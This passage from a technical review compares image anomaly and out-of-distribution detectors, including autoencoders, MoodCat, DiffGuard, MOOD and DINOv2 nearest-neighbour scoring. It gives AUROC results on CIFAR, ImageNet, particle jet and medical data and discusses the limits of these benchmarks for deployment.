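With a model trained on each collection, the new score was barely better than reconstruction error at finding unseen classes. It was much better at finding other kinds of image, which should have been the easier task. Reconstruction error did hardly better on other kinds of image than on unseen classes, and for skin images it did worse (0.660 on other kinds of image, 0.748 on unseen classes). Part of the new score's advantage might come from a rule that also flags unusually low scores, since simple images can then no longer pass just because they are easy to copy.

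### Swapping two kinds of particle jet

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider want to detect new particles whose appearance they can't predict. Finke and colleagues tested an autoencoder on simulated jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from a collision. They turned each jet into a 40 × 40 pixel image in which brightness shows how much momentum arrives at each point. Most jets start from a light quark or a gluon and are called QCD jets, after the theory of the strong force. A top quark decays into three smaller sprays, so its jets have a more complex shape and usually more non-zero pixels.

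A network trained on 100,000 QCD jets detected top jets with an AUROC of 0.912. When the team trained on top jets instead, the AUROC for detecting QCD jets was 0.365, worse than guessing.

The two values add up to 1.277. They would add up to 1 if the score did not depend on training, so training had some effect. It made the network better at copying top jets and worse at copying QCD jets, but not by enough to reverse the order. The gap of 0.547 between the values reflects the difference in complexity, which helped the detector in one test and hurt it in the other. If the team had run only the first test, the 0.912 would have looked like evidence of a general ability to find unfamiliar jets.

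Part of the cause was that the network reproduced the few brightest pixels well and ignored most of the others. Finke and colleagues therefore brightened the dim pixels before training:

| Change to pixel values | Top jets as anomalies | QCD jets as anomalies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.365 | 1.277 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 | 1.485 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 | 1.430 |
| All non-zero pixels made equal | 0.404 | 0.704 | 1.108 |

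The fourth root nearly removed the asymmetry but made top jets considerably harder to detect. The last row shows the opposite bias. Even the improved results for QCD jets depended mostly on pixel counts, and none of these networks beat a rule that flags jets with few non-zero pixels. A balanced swap test is a useful check, but it doesn't prove that a detector will recognise a third kind of jet.

Training on QCD jets doesn't guarantee success either. In the student thesis *Investigation of Autoencoders for Jet Images in Particle Physics*, Lastow (2021) trained an autoencoder on QCD jets and tried to use it to detect jets from W bosons, another heavy particle. It reconstructed the W boson jets with even smaller errors than the QCD jets, which made detection impossible.

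### Conditions for success

Yamaç and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers still don't understand well enough when autoencoder detection is reliable. In these applications it worked best when normal images were uniform and anomalies added strong contrast or extra structure. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025), a study of a technique that uses electron beams to examine materials, fits this pattern. It suggests that the anomalies add complexity that the network can't learn to copy. The errors formed two separate clusters, so the team could use an image's error to estimate the probability that it was normal, and set a threshold based on that probability. This would be much less useful if the clusters overlapped, as they did on the KITTI photographs.

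The training images also have to be free of anomalies. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in 3D brain MRI using deep learning* (2022) reports that even a few unhealthy scans among the healthy ones noticeably weakened detection. Removing training scans with unusually large reconstruction errors reduced this effect.

Several of the good results also relied on known anomalies. Frotscher and colleagues set their thresholds using 92 scans that included every type of lesion in the test, and the driving score of 0.993 came from the best of many networks compared on the same test images. The method therefore suits engineers who already know roughly what anomalies will look like.

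### From test images to working systems

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. On the first driving simulator, a threshold that caught all 31 images with vehicles also flagged 61% of the empty roads. A threshold that missed one of the 31 flagged only 5%. Because one image made that difference, the test is too small to determine where a car maker should set the threshold. Even a detector that catches all 31 could have a true miss rate of about 9%.

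A false-alarm rate of 5% is still high for a camera. At 30 frames per second, that is about 90 false alarms a minute, probably in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. If one frame in a thousand showed a real anomaly, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine.

Simulations also leave out details that could change the errors. The highway images show only sunny days, and Mosin and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently found lower performance on real images. The jet simulations omit the other collisions that happen at the same time in the real machine, and particles from those collisions could add pixels to every image.

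The medical studies used real scans, but evaluated the results retrospectively by comparing them with experts' markings. Those markings can be incomplete. The 2021 paper by Meissen and colleagues mentions a detector, based on codes instead of reconstructions, that found damage an expert radiologist had missed. Thresholds also may not work as well at a new hospital. Those used by Frotscher and colleagues produced very different false-alarm rates on three collections of healthy brain scans. None of these studies measured whether an alarm improved a diagnosis.

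The robot study did include live trials, in which the new detector caught 90% to 100% of the failures, depending on their type, with 20 trials per type. But Wang and colleagues did not run the reconstruction-based detectors in those trials, so the trials provide no evidence about how reconstruction error would perform on a working robot.

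## Scores that compare content instead of pixels

If autoencoders miss new classes because they are scored on pixel error, a score that compares what the input and its reconstruction depict should detect those classes much better. But no such score can detect an unfamiliar image that the model reproduces faithfully, so the model also has to generate something different from the input. Several detectors try to do this by conditioning an image generator on a familiar class.

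### MoodCat: redrawing an image to fit its label

Yang, Gao and Xu, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking*, introduced a detector of this kind in 2022 and called it MoodCat. It works alongside an image classifier and tests whether an image fits the label that the classifier gave it. If a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a photograph of a camel, the steps are:

1. The classifier assigns the closest label it has, perhaps "horse".
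2. MoodCat hides a random part of the photograph, between 10% and 30% of it.
3. An encoder turns the rest into a code, and a decoder draws a complete new image from the code and the label "horse".
4. A comparison network receives the original, the new image and the label, and scores how well they match.

If the photograph shows a horse, its code matches the label, and the decoder can produce an image close to the original. The camel's code conflicts with the "horse" label, so the decoder's image should look more like a horse than the original does.

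The decoder trains on familiar images with their correct labels. Each class has its own factors that rescale the decoder's internal responses, so the label can affect the whole picture. The comparison network needs examples of mismatches, but MoodCat trains without unfamiliar images, so Yang, Gao and Xu made them by redrawing familiar images with a wrong label, such as a frog with the label "truck". Training pushes the network's output above 1 for images redrawn with the right label and below −1 for those redrawn with a wrong one.

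With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, MoodCat's AUROC was 0.899 on CIFAR-100 and 0.930 on SVHN's house numbers. LMD, which also hides parts of the image but uses no label, scored 0.607 and 0.992 on the same tests. MoodCat's results are much closer together, as expected if its score depends on content. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, MoodCat scored 0.859. Its two CIFAR results add up to 1.758, compared with 1.175 for LMD.

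Part of MoodCat's lead comes from easier conditions. It had class labels to learn from, and its benchmark leaves out unfamiliar images whose content matches a familiar class. The energy score, which condenses the classifier's raw outputs into one number, is a fairer comparison and reached 0.797 on the same filtered CIFAR-100 images.

### How much the label contributes

Yang, Gao and Xu also tested parts of MoodCat separately, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. DISTS, a distance similar to LPIPS, combines structure and texture.

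| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All three comparisons | 0.896 |
| Learned comparison network only | 0.891 |
| LPIPS and DISTS | 0.748 |
| LPIPS only | 0.739 |
| DISTS only | 0.721 |
| No label for the generator | 0.636 |

Without the label, MoodCat does hardly better than LMD, which supports the idea that its advantage comes from forcing a mismatch. But the drop from 0.896 to 0.636 probably overstates the effect. The comparison network is trained on images redrawn with wrong labels, so the version without labels presumably couldn't use that network. If so, 0.636 should be compared with 0.748, the score with the label but without the network, and the label adds 0.112 instead of 0.260.

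Masking parts of the images mattered much less. In a separate test, the AUROC stayed between 0.908 and 0.918 with or without masking.

The comparison network's large lead over LPIPS is harder to interpret. The network receives the original image and the label, so it could learn to check whether they match and ignore the redrawn image. That would still test content, but it would make the redrawing unnecessary. LPIPS never receives the label, so its 0.739 is a better measure of how much the redrawn images help with detection.

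### DiffGuard: the same idea for larger photographs

A generator whose output must match both an image and a label is hard to train when the two conflict, especially on a dataset as varied as ImageNet. *DIFFGUARD* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this training by using pre-trained diffusion models.

DiffGuard first runs a model's denoising steps in reverse, which gradually turns the photograph into noise. This noise still carries enough information for the model to restore the photograph approximately. DiffGuard then runs the steps forwards again while steering them towards the classifier's label. One way to steer uses a model that can predict the noise with or without a label:

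guided prediction = (prediction without label) + ω × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

When ω is 0, the model restores the photograph without using the label, and larger values make the result match the label more closely. If ω is too small, a camel labelled "horse" still looks like a camel, but if it is too large, even a real horse changes noticeably. Gao and colleagues therefore apply the label only to the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier's decision.

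The other way to steer uses a classifier to find small changes that would make the label more probable. Diffusion models usually rely on a special classifier trained on noisy images, but its labels differed from those of the classifier that DiffGuard was supposed to protect on nearly 35% of ImageNet photographs. DiffGuard uses the protected classifier instead. To avoid giving it noisy images, DiffGuard applies it to the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image, and cuts out random pieces of that estimate to strengthen the guidance. These two changes raised the average AUROC on four ImageNet tests from 0.556 to 0.766.

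The table compares this version with the energy score and a nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an image's classifier features are from those of training images.

| Unfamiliar collection | DiffGuard | Energy score | Nearest neighbour | DiffGuard with nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| iNaturalist | 0.858 | 0.906 | 0.851 | 0.902 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.823 | 0.892 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
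| ImageNet-O | 0.652 | 0.419 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.734 | 0.808 | 0.829 |

On its own, DiffGuard did worse on average than the nearest-neighbour score, which generates no images. It was more useful in a combined detector that relies on the nearest-neighbour score when that score is clearly high or low and uses DiffGuard for the remaining images. DiffGuard also did better than the energy score on ImageNet-O, a set of images that classifiers tend to mistake for familiar classes with high confidence. This version of DiffGuard takes about 20 seconds per image on a graphics processor. A faster version takes about two seconds, but its average AUROC was only 0.710.

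On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DiffGuard reached 0.899. DiffNB, an earlier detector built on the same diffusion model, reached 0.898 without trying to enlarge the mismatch. Both measure how much the classifier's raw outputs change between the original and the generated image. For this pair of datasets, comparing those outputs therefore seems to matter more than forcing a mismatch.

### When a wrong label changes too little

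MoodCat and DiffGuard both depend on the classifier's label. A familiar image with a wrong label can cause a false alarm, while an unfamiliar image goes undetected if regenerating it to match its label hardly changes it.

Gao and colleagues measured this dependence with a hypothetical ideal classifier that gives every familiar image its correct label and every unfamiliar image a random one. With this classifier, the AUROC on the CIFAR pair rose from 0.899 to 0.983.

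Correct labels for the familiar images can explain only part of this gain. The same type of classifier labelled 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in the MoodCat tests. AUROC is an average over the familiar images, so correcting the labels of the other 5% could add at most 0.05. The remaining gain, at least 0.03, must come from the random labels. A real classifier would probably call a wolf a dog, and redrawing a wolf as a dog changes little. A random label is more likely to be something like "truck" or "frog", and redrawing the wolf as one of those would change the picture a lot.

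Engineers can't copy this trick, because they would have to know which images are unfamiliar before assigning the random labels. The method is therefore weakest when a new class closely resembles a familiar one, which is also when a classifier's mistake is hardest to notice.

On ImageNet, the ideal classifier raised the average from 0.766 to 0.897 for the slower version and from 0.710 to 0.966 for the faster one. Mistakes on familiar images probably matter more here, since a standard classifier of the type used misclassifies roughly a quarter of ImageNet photographs.

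Better labels can't fix every failure. Gao and colleagues found unfamiliar images in which only a small area conflicted with the label, so the overall difference was small. They also found familiar images that the diffusion model redrew badly, including dark or single-coloured pictures such as photographs of jellyfish.

### A street scene drawn from its labels

In MoodCat and DiffGuard, the generator receives information from the original image and may copy some of it. Haldimann, Blum and colleagues (2019), in *This is not what I imagined*, had already tried a stricter design for street scenes. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, sky or another known class, and a GAN generates a new scene from this map of labels alone.

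If a boat stands by the road, the map has no label for it and must show it as something else. The generator can't copy the boat's colours or texture because it never receives them. This design should therefore almost guarantee premise 2, that the model reconstructs unfamiliar images badly.

But familiar objects change too. A red car may come back blue, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would be useless. Haldimann and colleagues instead trained a network to compare small patches of the photograph and the redrawn scene. In matching training pairs, both patches came from the same place in the two images. In mismatched pairs, the second patch came from another redrawn scene with different labels.

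The method was tested on 100 street photographs that contained boats or snow. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.547, barely better than guessing, while a simple measure of the segmentation network's uncertainty about each pixel reached 0.726. The test also counted familiar objects with wrong labels as errors to detect, which probably favoured the simpler measure.

Haldimann and colleagues found that slight differences in brightness between the photograph and the redrawn scene always set off the detector. Although the network was trained to compare content, it was still sensitive to brightness, as pixel error is. The GAN's low resolution and unstable training also hurt the comparison. Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, so this result is weak evidence about how well the same design would work today.

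### Reconstructing features

A detector can also avoid comparing pixels by reconstructing the features a classifier computes from the image. Zhou did this in 2022 with the features from the layer just before the classifier's output.

The compression argument only covers images whose codes fall among the familiar ones. Codes that fall elsewhere are easiest to notice when the familiar codes fill a small, tightly packed region. But codes confined to such a region can't hold all the detail of a photograph, so the decoder reconstructs even familiar images poorly. Features leave out much of that detail, so a smaller code is enough to reconstruct them.

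Zhou's code is a list of class probabilities. For a familiar image, one probability is usually close to 1, so a code with no probability close to 1 lies outside the familiar region. The encoder converts features to raw class scores, then converts those scores to probabilities. Each step has its own decoder, which is trained to reverse it. The final score combines the largest probability with the errors of the two decoders.

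Replacing pixels with features made detection worse at first. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, Zhou tested crops from TinyImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes:

| Reconstruction and distance | TinyImageNet crops | LSUN crops |
|---|---|---|
| Image, ordinary distance | 0.892 | 0.700 |
| Features, ordinary distance | 0.367 | 0.075 |
| Features, normalised distance | 0.986 | 0.981 |
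| Zhou's complete method | 0.994 | 0.990 |

Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker responses in a classifier, and small numbers leave less room for error. Zhou proved that the largest possible error grows roughly in proportion to the size of the features. Low-contrast images have a low pixel error for the same reason. The remedy is to divide the error by the size of the original features, f:

normalised error = ‖f − copy of f‖ / ‖f‖

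Suppose a familiar image has features of length 10 and its copy is off by 2, while an unfamiliar image has features of length 2 and its copy is off by 1. The familiar image has the larger error, so the ordinary score ranks it as the less familiar of the two. Dividing each error by the length of the image's features gives normalised errors of 0.2 for the familiar image and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, which is the correct order.

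These results show that a content-based description can fail as badly as pixels if the distance depends on the strength of the signal. They are weaker evidence about new classes, because Zhou didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and the TinyImageNet and LSUN images may differ from CIFAR photographs in cropping and resizing.

The method also requires a classifier that makes very confident predictions for familiar images. To get this confidence, Zhou trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This reduced one type of network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%.

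### Unfamiliar features can also be easy to copy

In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reconstruct features with a diffusion model. They average the responses of an ImageNet-trained classifier at five depths, which gives 720 numbers per image. They then add noise to these numbers, remove it with a network and compare the result with the original features.

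On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this gave an AUROC of 0.875 with mean squared error and 0.856 with cosine similarity. It is hard to tell how much the features contributed, because the scores reported for DDPM-OOD, which denoises pixels, differ. Yang, Cheng and colleagues list 0.824, which would put the gain from using features at about 0.05, but Javid and colleagues list 0.618, which would put it at about 0.26. With the two datasets swapped, the feature method scored 0.705 with mean squared error and 0.646 with cosine similarity.

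Comparing features instead of pixels doesn't by itself solve the copying problem. In another experiment, Yang, Cheng and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on the same features, and its AUROC on house numbers was only 0.577, compared with 0.989 for the diffusion version. The autoencoder's inner layers were twice as wide as its input, so it had no bottleneck and could probably pass many unfamiliar features through almost unchanged. The diffusion version also did badly when the researchers added very little noise, because it then reconstructed familiar and unfamiliar features equally well.

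The features retain some information about how an image looks, partly because the early layers of a classifier respond to colours and edges. The method failed on some unfamiliar images whose colours resembled those of familiar ones. It scored 0.999 on TinyImageNet with cosine similarity, far above its 0.856 on CIFAR-100. This gap may again come from resizing.

### Masked image modelling

Masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images, looks like a counterexample to the case against reconstruction. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that MOOD, a detector built on such a network, recognises new classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The paper attributes this success to the reconstruction task.

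However, MOOD uses reconstruction only for training. Training hides some patches of each photograph, and the network learns to predict the matching entries in a fixed dictionary of visual patterns rather than the missing pixel values. To score a new image, MOOD computes its features with no patches hidden and measures their Mahalanobis distance from those of familiar images. An image that the network could fill in perfectly may still get a high score.

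The reconstruction task isn't enough to produce good features either. After masked image modelling on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, Li and colleagues trained the network further with labels. They tested the effect of each stage, with the familiar collection named first:

| Training after masked image modelling | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
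| None | 0.629 | 0.422 |
| Labels of ImageNet-21k | 0.900 | 0.620 |
| Labels of the familiar collection | 0.946 | 0.837 |
| Both | 0.994 | 0.983 |

Without any labels, the features did little better than LMD in one direction and worse than guessing in the other. Most of the improvement came from learning to classify.

Reconstruction still helped as a first stage. When the team replaced it with ordinary classification training, the two results were 0.986 and 0.935. Reconstruction's advantage was small with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection but considerable with CIFAR-100.

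MOOD also averaged an AUROC of 0.978 on CIFAR-10's one-class tests, compared with 0.717 for the nested autoencoders of Yamaç and colleagues. Similar animals remained difficult, with an AUROC of 0.755 when cats were the familiar class and dogs were the anomalies.

### Nearest neighbours among pretrained features

By 2026, a detector could detect new classes well without any training on the familiar images. Bhuyan's detector uses DINOv2, a large network that learned general-purpose features from unlabeled photographs. The detector stores the features of the CIFAR-10 training photographs. For a new image, it measures the distance to the 50th-nearest set of stored features and treats the image as unfamiliar if that distance is large.

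The nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.976 when separating CIFAR-100 from the familiar CIFAR-10 images, and 0.930 with the two collections swapped. These results add up to 1.906, compared with 1.533 for DUO, the best pixel-based diffusion detector. The score also separated close-up textures and celebrity faces from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

The choice of encoder matters a great deal. Bhuyan compared DINOv2 with CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and with the features of a ResNet-50 classifier. For each encoder, the comparison included the nearest-neighbour score and a diffusion model that estimates how probable an image's features are. The table gives the AUROC for new classes (CIFAR-100) and for corrupted versions of familiar photographs (CIFAR-10-C):

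| Encoder | New classes, density | Corrupted, density | New classes, neighbours | Corrupted, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.964 | 0.569 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| CLIP | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

The density model for DINOv2 detects new classes but barely responds to blur and noise, while the one for ResNet-50 detects such corruption almost every time but misses many new classes.

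Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's result to its training, which makes its features insensitive to corruption. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score reaches 0.867 with the same encoder. The features must still contain information about corruption that the density model doesn't use.

A detector of new content should ignore blur, but doing so is a fault in a detector meant to warn an engineer whenever a classifier might make a mistake.

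### Predicting and covering the blind spots

Bhuyan proposes a way to check for this blind spot before using a detector, without any unfamiliar images. The check is to blur familiar images, add noise to them and measure how far their average log-likelihood falls. The drop was between 81 and 93 for the two DINOv2 models and 4,171 for the more sensitive of the two ResNet-50 models. Across six density models, two per encoder, the size of the drop predicted the exact order of their AUROCs on CIFAR-10-C. But CIFAR-10-C itself contains blur and noise, and Bhuyan cautions that the check may not predict sensitivity to other changes.

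Bhuyan's detector combines three encoders. It converts each encoder's score for an image into a p-value, the share of familiar images whose scores from that encoder are at least as unusual, and uses the smallest of the three. It therefore flags the image if any one encoder gives it a sufficiently unusual score.

Combining tests to get this coverage increases false alarms. If three independent tests each flag 5% of familiar images, about 14% of those images are flagged by at least one test. To keep the total at 5%, each test may flag only about 1.7%, which makes it less sensitive. The combined detector scored 0.942 on new classes, 0.963 on corrupted images and 0.951 on house numbers. It has no severe weakness on any of the three, but on new classes it does worse than the nearest-neighbour score with DINOv2 alone.

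The combination also has limits. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, it scored only 0.806 on house numbers, while LMD scored 0.985. A detector that reacts to how an image looks can therefore still be better at finding a new image style.

### Have the encoders seen the unfamiliar classes?

An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 has never processed a picture of a wolf, but DINOv2 has almost certainly processed many, along with pictures of most other things in CIFAR-100. So in Bhuyan's test, an "unfamiliar" class is only one that is missing from the stored CIFAR-10 photographs.

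The objection weakens these results as a test of why pixel error fails, because the nearest-neighbour detector (0.976) and the plain autoencoder (0.510) differ in training data and network as well as in how they score images. The detector's results are still valid, since it didn't use labels showing which test images were unfamiliar, and an engineer is free to use a pretrained encoder.

In the MOOD experiments, adding the labels of ImageNet-21k to pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.994 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, and from 0.837 to 0.983 with CIFAR-100. In the CIFAR-100 test, the unfamiliar classes were everyday things such as airplanes, cats and ships. ImageNet-21k also contains these, so the network had already learned to recognise the classes that counted as new in the test.

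Training on such images is not enough, however. The same network had already processed ImageNet-21k's photographs during masked image modelling, but its AUROC without labels was only 0.629. The ResNet-50 encoder reached only 0.775 with nearest neighbours, although its training presumably included labelled images of wolves and snakes.

Detectors that use no outside data also do much better than pixel error at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. In Bhuyan's comparison, a detector scored 0.885 by flagging images that got a low top probability from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. MoodCat's learned comparison scored 0.891 on its filtered version of the test. Both used CIFAR-10's labels, but DUO scored 0.876 without them. So pretraining can't explain all of the advantage over plain autoencoders, though it may explain much of the remaining gap to 0.976.

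A cleaner test would remove every picture of certain classes from the pretraining data, retrain the encoder and use those classes as the unfamiliar ones. Until someone does this, results on common animals and vehicles are a poor guide to how a pretrained encoder would handle things that are rare in or absent from its pretraining data, such as an unusual machine part or a rare lesion.
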